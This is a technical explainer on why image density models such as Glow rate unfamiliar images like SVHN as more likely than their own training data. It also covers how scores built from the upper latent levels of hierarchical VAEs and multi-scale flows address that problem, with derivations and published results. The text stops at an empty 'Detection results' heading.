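# Novelty detection with the upper latent levels of hierarchical VAEs and multi-scale flows

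## Why an image model can find unfamiliar images more likely than familiar ones

A novelty detector flags inputs that are unlike a machine-learning system's training data. The system can then decline to answer or pass the case to a person instead of returning a confident guess.

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed one way to build such a detector, which is to model the probability density of the training inputs and make no prediction wherever that density is low. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The method needs no labels and no examples of OOD inputs. By 2018, neural networks could fit densities to photographs well enough to generate convincing new ones, so researchers had good reason to expect the method to work on images.

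Novelty detection by likelihood failed on what looked like an easy case. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a 2018 density model for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow then gave photographs of house numbers, from a collection called SVHN, a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's test images. The table shows the averages in bits per dimension, a scale on which lower means more likely.

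| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images do not explain the averages. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so the choice of model does not explain it either. Averaging five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged, and the reversal held throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, a Glow trained on SVHN correctly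 rates CIFAR-10 as less likely, so the reversal occurs in only one direction. Eight years later, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still treat the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair as a failure that needs fixing.

### Likelihood and bits per dimension

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of $D = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers. A generative model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a density $p_\theta(x)$ to every list $x$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training images. In this literature, the *likelihood* of an image means this density, which is not a probability. A probability is the integral of the density over a region, and a region of high density can be so small that it holds almost none of the total probability.

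Bits per dimension is the same quantity on a more readable scale:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x).$$

For pixels that take 256 values, a model that treats all values as equally likely scores 8. The gap between 3.464 and 2.389 applies to each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so it adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a density higher by a factor of roughly $2^{3300}$.

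A density must integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, but this constraint is too weak to make Bishop's recipe safe. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of outside images, there is a second density that agrees with the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the outside images. Both densities score the same on the training objective, so which images end up with low density depends on the architecture and the training procedure, not on maximum likelihood alone.

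### Variational autoencoders

Two families of architecture matter here, and both describe an image through *latent variables*, quantities that the data do not record and that the model introduces to account for them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), generation starts with a latent vector $z$ drawn from a simple prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. A neural network, the decoder, then turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x|z)$. The likelihood of an image is an average over every $z$ that might have produced it,

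$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and nobody can compute this integral exactly for a model of useful size. A VAE therefore includes an encoder, a second network that takes the image and outputs an approximate posterior $q_\phi(z|x)$, that is, a guess at which values of $z$ could have produced it. With the encoder one can compute the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, which never exceeds the log-likelihood:

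$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from $z$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, and it penalises each bit of information that $z$ carries about the image. Training maximises $\mathcal{L}$, and VAE-based detectors use $\mathcal{L}$ in place of the log-likelihood.

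A hierarchical VAE replaces the single $z$ with a chain $z_1, \dots, z_L$. Here $z_1$ is nearest the pixels and $z_L$ is at the top. Generation runs downward:

$$p_\theta(x, z) = p_\theta(x|z_1)\,p_\theta(z_1|z_2)\cdots p_\theta(z_{L-1}|z_L)\,p(z_L).$$

Inference, the step from an image back to its latent variables, can run in either direction. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, set out both forms:

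$$\text{bottom-up: } q_\phi(z|x) = q_\phi(z_1|x)\prod_{i=2}^{L} q_\phi(z_i|z_{i-1}), \qquad \text{top-down: } q_\phi(z|x) = q_\phi(z_L|x)\prod_{i=L-1}^{1} q_\phi(z_i|z_{i+1}).$$

Bottom-up inference computes $z_1$ from the image, then $z_2$ from $z_1$, and so on. Top-down inference computes the top variable first, then the lower ones in order. In working top-down models, each step also receives features of the image. Top-down models are easier to train, but Havtorn and colleagues chose bottom-up inference for their basic model because it makes the top variable depend on all those below it. They suspect this helps the top variable represent what an image depicts, and they left open whether top-down models are at any disadvantage.

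### Flows

A *normalizing flow* avoids the intractable integral by making the path between image and latent vector reversible. It is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size, and the model assumes that $z$ follows a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

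The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or squeezes volume around $x$. Without it the density would no longer integrate to one.

Glow and its predecessor RealNVP build $f$ out of *affine coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two parts and leaves one of them, $x_{\text{id}}$, alone. A neural network reads $x_{\text{id}}$ and computes a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$, which the layer applies to the other part:

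$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

This step is invertible because the output contains $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged, so $s$ and $t$ can be recomputed from it. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$.

Pushing all 3,072 numbers through every layer is expensive, so most image flows are *multi-scale*: at each resolution they set aside part of the variables and pass on the rest. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, used a Glow with three scales. The first rearranges a 32 × 32 image into a 16 × 16 grid with 12 channels, transforms it, sets half of the result aside as $z_1$ (1,536 numbers) and hands on the other half, $h_1$. The middle scale works on an 8 × 8 grid and sets aside $z_2$ (768 numbers). The last works on a 4 × 4 grid and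 outputs $z_3$, the remaining 768. Writing $h_0 = x$, $y_1 = (h_1, z_1)$, $y_2 = (h_2, z_2)$ and $y_3 = z_3$, the log-likelihood splits into one contribution per scale:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x), \qquad c_i(x) = \log p(z_i) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right|.$$

A *level* is a latent layer of a hierarchical VAE or a scale of a multi-scale flow. The *upper levels* are those furthest from the pixels.

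### Test sets and the AUROC

Researchers test a detector by training on one dataset and treating another as novel. The same few collections recur.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- CIFAR-100: photographs in the same format and style, with 100 kinds of object.
- SVHN: about 99,000 colour images of house numbers, also 32 × 32.
- MNIST: 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28.
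- Fashion-MNIST: 70,000 grey-scale images of clothing in the MNIST format.
- notMNIST: letters in many typefaces, again in the MNIST format.
- CelebA: photographs of celebrities' faces.
- LSUN: photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.
- ImageNet: a large and varied collection of photographs, which density modellers usually shrink to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64.
- 80 Million Tiny Images: a very broad collection of 32 × 32 images, often just "Tiny Images".

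The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more novel than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, a perfect detector gives 100, and a value well below 50 means the detector tends to rank OOD images as less novel. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 5.5 per cent for the raw likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 99.1 per cent with the datasets swapped.

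A score of 5.5 means that the likelihood separates familiar from unfamiliar images very well, but in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would raise the score to 94.5 but would not give a usable detector. In the same experiments, a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST scored 13.3 against MNIST but 80.2 against notMNIST, so a reversed ranking would catch the digits and miss the letters. Someone who does not know what kind of novelty to expect cannot know whether high or low likelihood indicates it.

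House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in appearance as well as content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates *semantic shift*, where classes appear that were absent from training, from *covariate shift*, where the classes stay the same but the rendering changes. It also distinguishes near and far cases of semantic shift. A *near-distribution test* uses new images that share the style and pixel statistics of the training images and differ mainly in what they depict. The standard example is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Such a test is harder than the SVHN pair because a detector can't use texture, contrast or camera differences to identify the new images.

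### Evidence that local pixel statistics dominate

Nalisnick's group offered a first explanation of what determines the likelihood. They used a variant of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image, and approximated the gap in average log-likelihood between two datasets with a second-order expansion. If the datasets have about the same mean image, the approximation gives the higher likelihood to the one with less pixel variance, whatever the network's weights. SVHN has about the same mean image as CIFAR-10, and its variance, summed over pixels, is lower in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first). When the group reduced the contrast of images from both datasets by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both went up. The derivation does not apply to ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image, but it suggested that a property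 as simple as pixel variance might determine which dataset gets the higher likelihood.

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested that idea on ordinary Glow by looking for simpler quantities that order images the same way. The crudest starts by subtracting from each pixel the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. A 100-bin histogram of these differences gives each pixel a log-probability, and the sum over the image is a pseudo-likelihood. This uses no neural network and no information about anything larger than three pixels across. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, its rank correlation with Glow's likelihood exceeded 0.83, whether Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN or Tiny Images.

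They next trained small Glows that split each image into sixteen patches of 8 × 8 pixels and treated them as independent. These models cannot represent a shape that spans more than one patch, as most objects in CIFAR-10 do. Their likelihoods still correlated above 0.95 with those of the full model.

Correlations like these could arise because texture and content go together in natural photographs, so a third experiment separated the two. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The amplitudes capture how much fine and coarse variation an image has, while the phases determine where the edges fall and therefore what a person recognises. Schirrmeister's group combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The hybrids look like the image that supplied the phases, but their Glow likelihoods had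 a correlation above 0.8 with those of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with those of the phase image. This is the most direct evidence of the set, because the visible content changed while the likelihood ranking stayed largely intact.

Models can learn such generic statistics from almost any photographs. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images rank images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. On CIFAR-10, the Glow trained on Tiny Images reached 3.41 bits per dimension, compared with 3.40 for a Glow trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Tiny Images contains the CIFAR pictures, but leaving them out made no substantial difference. The gap was larger on SVHN, where the Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.07 and the one trained on Tiny Images reached 2.34.

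The architecture is partly responsible. Convolutional networks compute each output from a small neighbourhood, which favours local regularities. When Schirrmeister's group replaced the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers and trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 15 to 81, even though the new network was a far worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension against 2.9. A worse fit to the data can therefore go with much better detection. The comparison covers only one pair of datasets, and the fully connected network was also shallower and kept some of its weights at their random starting values, so the loss of convolutions may not account for the whole 66-point difference.

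Kirichenko and colleagues traced this behaviour to the flow's coupling layers. A coupling layer can raise the likelihood by making $s$ large, but a large $s$ also magnifies whatever is left of $x_{\text{change}}$ after the shift, and large values have low density under the Gaussian. A large $s$ therefore helps only if $-t(x_{\text{id}})$ closely predicts $x_{\text{change}}$. In RealNVP the split is often a checkerboard, so every pixel to be predicted has known neighbours on all sides, and copying a neighbour's colour is a good guess. This works equally well on kinds of images that were not in the training data. Their visualisations show a RealNVP trained on clothing accurately predicting the hidden pixels of handwritten digits, with the largest values of $s$ on flat backgrounds. A plain image with big areas of one colour therefore gets a high likelihood under almost any such model, which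 fits the 0.589 bits per dimension for constant images.

The group then blocked this shortcut by letting each layer see only the top or the bottom half of the image. Early layers learned to encode information about one half in the other, and later layers decoded it, again on digits as well as clothes. Flows can still tell datasets apart, however. When the group trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two cleanly, but CelebA, which was not used in training, still received about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10.

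Most of this evidence concerns Glow and RealNVP, which are no longer strong density models. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, dates the decline of interest in flows to around 2021 to 2022 and their revival to 2025, when a team at Apple introduced TarFlow. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, TarFlow reaches 2.99 bits per dimension and Glow 3.81, in a comparison from *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026). That paper's own model, which is not a flow, gives its highest densities to sharp images and its lowest to blurrier ones and to regular geometric patterns, so not all density models favor smooth images. Sharpness is still a local property, though, and nothing in the ranking suggests that the density now depends mainly on content. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still cites the general diagnosis among the established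 reasons why likelihood fails as a novelty score.

### Counting dimensions

Havtorn and colleagues add a reason why the lower levels should outweigh the upper ones even when the upper ones hold the useful information. In a hierarchical VAE with bottom-up inference, the divergence term of the ELBO is a sum with one part, $a_i$, per level (here $z_0$ stands for the image, and at the top level $p_\theta(z_L|z_{L+1})$ simply means the prior $p(z_L)$):

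$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z)\big) = a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_L, \qquad a_i = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(z_i|z_{i+1}) - \log q_\phi(z_i|z_{i-1})\big].$$

Each $z_i$ is a vector whose coordinates are independent given the neighbouring level, so each logarithm is a sum over coordinates, and a level with more coordinates contributes more terms. In the layer sizes that the paper lists for colour images, $z_1$ has 16 × 16 × 128 = 32,768 coordinates, $z_2$ has 4,096 and $z_3$ has 32. Suppose a strange object lowers the log-ratio of every coordinate in $z_3$ by one nat (the unit of the natural logarithm). A rise of one thousandth of a nat per coordinate in $z_1$, for example from a slightly smoother background, would be enough to cancel the total drop.

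An appendix to the paper extends the argument from the ELBO to the exact likelihood, at the price of some strong assumptions. The decoder is deterministic, so that an image is a fixed function of the top variable, $x = f_1(f_2(\cdots f_L(z_L)))$. Each $f_i$ maps $d_i$ numbers to $d_{i-1}$ numbers, and the widths form a bottleneck, $D = d_0 \ge d_1 \ge \dots \ge d_L$. For any image that the decoder can produce, a change of variables gives

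$$\log p(x) = \log p(z_L) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\det J_i^{\top}J_i,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f_i$, with $d_{i-1}$ rows and $d_i$ columns. (The appendix prints these dimensions the other way round, which would make the determinant zero wherever a layer widens.) The determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix typically scales like $\lambda^d$ for some constant $\lambda$, so its logarithm grows in proportion to $d$, and the widest layers, next to the pixels, dominate the sum.

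To make "typically" precise, Havtorn's group assumes that the entries of each $J_i$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then $J_i^{\top}J_i$ follows a Wishart distribution, and its determinant is $\sigma^{2d_i}$ times a product of $d_i$ independent chi-squared variables, so the logarithm is again a sum of $d_i$ terms. They conclude that if the widths also change by a constant step from layer to layer, the factor a layer is expected to contribute to the likelihood shrinks faster than exponentially as the layer gets wider.

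None of these assumptions holds for a trained VAE. Its decoder outputs a distribution over images, and its derivatives after training are far from random. The paper's own models also have no bottleneck at $z_1$, whose 32,768 coordinates outnumber the 3,072 pixel values they describe. The argument from counting terms in the ELBO is stronger because it needs none of these assumptions, but it is incomplete. A coordinate that carries no information about the image adds nothing to the sum, so the width of a level sets only an upper limit on its influence. A large term that is the same for every image also has no effect on the ranking. For the lower levels to dominate the ranking, their contributions must *vary* more between images than those of the upper levels.

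Schirrmeister's group found that in Glow, the joint contribution of the first two scales to the likelihood varies far more from image to image than that of the last scale. The number of variables alone would not lead us to expect so large a difference, because the last scale of their Glow holds a quarter of all the variables, whereas the top layer of the VAE holds fewer than one in a thousand.

Both groups concluded that the lower levels should be left out of the score. In a hierarchical VAE, this means inferring only the upper latent variables from the image and letting the model fill in the lower ones from its prior. In a multi-scale flow, it means dropping $c_1$ and $c_2$ and ranking images by $c_3$ alone. Both methods assume that the upper levels represent what an image depicts, and not just its overall colour or layout. Counting dimensions cannot show that this is true.

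## Scoring with the upper layers of a hierarchical VAE

The first score of this kind appeared in *BIVA* (Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2019), a paper about building better density models. It described a hierarchical VAE with up to 20 latent layers and suggested that the top layers capture what an image depicts. Its novelty score is a second lower bound on the log-likelihood, computed with the encoder supplying only those top layers. In 2021, Havtorn and colleagues, including Maaløe, subtracted that bound from the ordinary ELBO and used the difference as their score.

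The method needs only one model trained in the usual way, without class labels, examples of novel images or a second model for comparison. Havtorn's group also explain the original failure. They regard the high likelihood of house numbers as expected and even desirable, because a model that has learned how edges and smooth surfaces behave should encode any image made of them efficiently. In their view, the density does not need correcting, and the upper layers already hold the information a detector needs.

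### The upper-layer bound

Choose a level $k$ and split the chain of latent variables there, into lower variables $z_{\le k} = (z_1, \dots, z_k)$ and upper variables $z_{>k} = (z_{k+1}, \dots, z_L)$. Generation runs downward, so the prior factorises as $p(z) = p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,p(z_{>k})$. Leaving out the parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log \int p(x|z)\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,p(z_{>k})\,dz.$$

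Multiplying and dividing by $q(z_{>k}|x)$, the encoder's posterior for the upper variables, changes nothing:

$$\log p(x) = \log \int q(z_{>k}|x)\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\left[\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right]dz.$$

The product in front of the bracket is itself a probability distribution over all the latent variables, so the integral is an average of the bracketed ratio. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound, the *upper-layer bound*:

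$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)}\left[\log\frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right].$$

The upper variables are sampled from the approximate posterior, and the lower ones from the model's conditional prior. When $k = 0$, there are no lower variables, so the formula is the ordinary ELBO.

In a model with three layers and $k = 2$, the encoder maps the image to a distribution over $z_3$ and draws a sample from it. The prior then samples $z_2$ given $z_3$, and $z_1$ given $z_2$. The decoder uses these samples to produce a distribution over pixel values. The bound is the log-probability of the actual image under that distribution, averaged over many draws, minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution for $z_3$ and its prior. All information about the image passes through $z_3$, so the reconstruction can be accurate only if the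 model can predict the remaining detail from $z_3$.

In bottom-up inference, the encoder computes $z_2$ from $z_1$ and $z_3$ from $z_2$, so it can't skip the lower layers. Havtorn and colleagues still run the encoder through these layers, but they pass the mean of each lower distribution upward instead of a random sample. The layers below the cut then act as a deterministic network, and the decoder never receives their values.

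In $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, the lower layers come from the prior. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, mistakenly say that the higher layers do, although one of their figure captions describes the bound correctly. Sampling the higher layers from the prior gives a different bound, which keeps the detailed lower variables and discards the upper ones. Havtorn's group define that bound in an appendix and suggest that it might help with images that are unusual in their low-level statistics, but they did not test this.

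The upper-layer bound is usually much looser than the ELBO, because lower variables sampled without using the image rarely fit it well. This isn't guaranteed, since an encoder could do worse than the prior, but Havtorn and colleagues observed it in every case.

### The BIVA experiment

In the Bidirectional-Inference Variational Autoencoder (BIVA), every layer except the top one has two parts. The encoder infers one part on a pass upward from the image and the other on a pass back down. Extra connections carry information from each layer to all the layers below it, which helps keep the upper layers in use. The 15-layer version for CIFAR-10 has 103 million parameters and reaches 3.12 bits per dimension, compared with the 3.35 that the BIVA paper lists for Glow. BIVA was therefore a strong density model for its time, so a poor fit could not explain a detection failure.

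Maaløe and colleagues trained this model on CIFAR-10 and computed $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ for the CIFAR-10 test images and for SVHN. The table gives the averages in bits per dimension.

| Layers inferred from the image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 ($k = 0$, the ELBO) | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| Top 6 ($k = 9$) | 20.93 | 26.76 |
| Top 4 ($k = 11$) | 35.34 | 58.82 |
| Top 2 ($k = 13$) | 79.36 | 121.04 |

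With all layers inferred, BIVA shows the familiar reversal, assigning higher likelihood to house numbers than to its own test images. Once the lower nine layers come from the prior, its own test images score higher, and the gap widens as $k$ rises. Maaløe's group took this to indicate that the upper layers hold high-level content that separates the two datasets.

A second experiment, with a six-layer BIVA trained on Fashion-MNIST, is a weaker test of the bound because the ELBO already separated clothing from MNIST digits. The average negative log-likelihood per image was 94.05 for clothing and 128.60 for digits. Sampling the two lowest layers from the prior narrowed this gap from 34.6 to 23.3, and sampling the four lowest widened it to 67.6. The smaller hierarchical VAE that Havtorn's group later trained on the same clothing images assigned higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, so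 this failure depends on the model as well as on the pair of datasets.

All these figures are averages, and the paper reports no AUROC. Two averages can be far apart even when many individual images fall on the wrong side of any threshold. Havtorn and colleagues judged that the published histograms overlap heavily, and found the same overlap when they applied the bound to their own models. *BIVA* also mentions a test on CelebA faces, but its results table has no row for them.

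### From the bound to a ratio

The remaining overlap has a plausible cause. $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ is still an estimate of $\log p(x)$, and $\log p(x)$ is the quantity that ranks house numbers above photographs of animals. Havtorn and colleagues therefore subtract it from the ELBO, which estimates the same quantity:

$$LLR^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{>k}(x).$$

A high value of this *layer likelihood ratio* suggests novelty. It is called a ratio because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio.

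To see what cancels, let $r(z)$ be any distribution over the latent variables. Since $p(x,z) = p(x)\,p(z|x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r(z)}\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{r(z)}\right] = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over latent variables that Bayes' rule would give if anyone could compute it. Choosing $r(z) = q(z|x)$ gives the ELBO. Choosing $r(z) = p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)$ gives the upper-layer bound, because the prior for the lower variables then appears in both numerator and denominator and drops out. Subtracting one from the other removes $\log p(x)$:

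$$LLR^{>k}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

The positive term measures how far the distribution over latent variables is from the true posterior when one infers the upper variables and samples the rest. The negative term is the encoder's error, and it can hinder detection. An encoder trained on clothing may infer a digit's latent variables badly, and a larger error lowers the digit's score.

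Importance weighting reduces this problem. Instead of averaging logarithms over single samples, one draws $S$ samples from the encoder, averages their weights first, and then takes the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p(x,z^{(s)})}{q(z^{(s)}|x)}\right].$$

This bound tightens as $S$ grows and approaches $\log p(x)$ in the limit. In that limit, replacing $\mathcal{L}$ with $\mathcal{L}_S$ in the ratio removes the encoder's error and leaves only the positive term. Havtorn and colleagues apply the weighting only to the ELBO. If they also applied it to $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$, both bounds would approach $\log p(x)$ and their difference would approach zero.

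### What the ratio measures

Havtorn's group conclude from this cancellation that the ratio measures divergence only in latent space and no longer relies on the troublesome likelihood of the pixels. The formula contains only distributions over latent variables, but the true posterior $p(z|x)$ is proportional to $p(x|z)\,p(z)$, so the posterior still depends on the decoder's pixel probabilities.

Writing out both bounds shows how much they matter. The algebra is exact for top-down inference, where the encoder's distribution factorises as $q(z|x) = q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)\,q(z_{>k}|x)$. The ELBO is then

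$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{>k}|x)\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k}|x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)\,\|\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\big)\Big],$$

and the upper-layer bound is

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{>k}|x)\,\|\,p(z_{>k})\big).$$

The divergence for the upper layers is the same in both, so it cancels along with $\log p(x)$. What remains is an average over $q(z_{>k}|x)$ of

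$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction lost by sampling the lower layers}} \;-\; \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)\,\|\,p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\big)}_{\text{lower-layer divergence}}.$$

The score is the drop in pixel reconstruction when the prior supplies the lower variables instead of the encoder, minus the lower-layer divergence. It measures how badly the upper layers predict the rest of the image, and does not depend on how probable the upper variables are. If an image has a value of $z_L$ that almost never occurs in the training data, both bounds fall by the same amount, so the score does not change.

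Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, reach the same cancellation from the formula with the two divergences. They show that if the encoder infers the lower variables accurately, the ratio is approximately

$$LLR^{>k}(x) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k}|x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,\|\,q(z_{\le k}|z_{>k},x)\big)\Big].$$

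This is a comparison between the lower variables that the model expects, given the upper ones, and those that the encoder finds in the image. For an ideal encoder it is also equal to

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_{>k}|x)}\Big[\log p(x|z_{>k}) - \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]\Big],$$

where $p(x|z_{>k})$ is the average of $p(x|z)$ over the lower variables. The score is thus the slack in Jensen's inequality for the lower layers. It is zero if every plausible setting of the lower variables explains the image equally well, and large if the typical setting explains it far worse than the best ones do.

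In a bottom-up model, the upper-layer terms cancel only approximately, because the ELBO uses a random sample of $z_k$ to infer $z_{k+1}$, whereas $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ uses a mean. The terms differ little as long as the upper layers are not very sensitive to the sampling noise below them.

The score can still be useful for detecting novel content. If the upper layers represent clothing, and the model has learned which details go with which garments, then it will predict a digit's details incorrectly and assign the digit a high score. But that score depends on the pixels, and detection works only if the upper layers respond to the content of the image and the layers below are predictable from them for familiar images. An ordinary photograph with an unusually busy background could also score high, since the upper variables can rarely predict every leaf.

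### A worked example

Havtorn and colleagues trained their own ten-layer BIVA on CIFAR-10 and published the average bounds. Converting the bounds to bits per dimension flips their sign, so in those units the log-likelihood ratio is the upper-layer bound minus the ELBO.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 3.46 | 2.35 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | 8.74 | 6.62 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | 19.7 | 25.1 |
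| $\mathcal{L}^{>3}$ | 37.3 | 59.0 |
| $LLR^{>1}$ | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| $LLR^{>2}$ | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| $LLR^{>3}$ | 33.8 | 56.7 |

At $k = 2$ the average SVHN house number scores 25.1 − 2.35 = 22.8 and the average CIFAR-10 image 19.7 − 3.46 = 16.2, so SVHN correctly looks more novel. At $k = 1$ the scores are 4.3 and 5.3, so CIFAR-10 wrongly looks more novel. When the model supplies only $z_1$, it evidently does so better for house numbers than for the photographs it was trained on, probably because house numbers are smoother. The ratio from the simpler hierarchical VAE in the same paper also puts the two datasets in the wrong order at $k = 1$ (14.1 for CIFAR-10 against 7.6 for SVHN) and in the right order at $k = 2$ (50.6 against 61.4). On Fashion-MNIST, $k = 1$ is enough. The published results use whichever $k$ gave the highest AUROC for each pair of datasets.

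These figures also show how much of the score comes from pixels. The decoder assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so $\log p(x|z)$ cannot exceed zero, and the divergence terms in the ELBO cannot add up to more than the ELBO's own 2.35 bits per dimension for SVHN. The upper-layer divergence is one part of that total. Of the 25.1 bits in $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$, then, at least 22.7 or so are reconstruction error. (The bound is exact for top-down inference and approximate for BIVA.)

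Encoding an image with a uniform guess over pixel values takes 8 bits per dimension. At $k = 2$, BIVA needs more than twice that even for CIFAR-10, and the 15-layer BIVA needed nearly ten times as much when it inferred only its top two layers. The numbers are this high because the decoder makes confident predictions. If it gives a pixel's true value a probability of one in a million, that value alone takes 20 bits, and the bound averages these bit counts across samples instead of letting the better samples dominate. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) objected in *Likelihood Regret* that BIVA's detection improved only slightly and came with much worse likelihood estimates. This is a correct criticism of the bound as a density estimate, but a detector only needs to rank images, and a very loose bound can still rank them correctly if it is looser for novel ones.

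In the example, at $k = 2$, the two datasets differ by 5.4 bits in the upper-layer bound and by 6.5 bits in the ratio. The extra 1.1 bits are the ELBO gap that makes plain likelihood fail. Because the ratio rises with the ELBO, a higher ELBO raises an image's novelty score. This helps detect house numbers, but it must make novel images with a low ELBO harder to detect.

### Detection results

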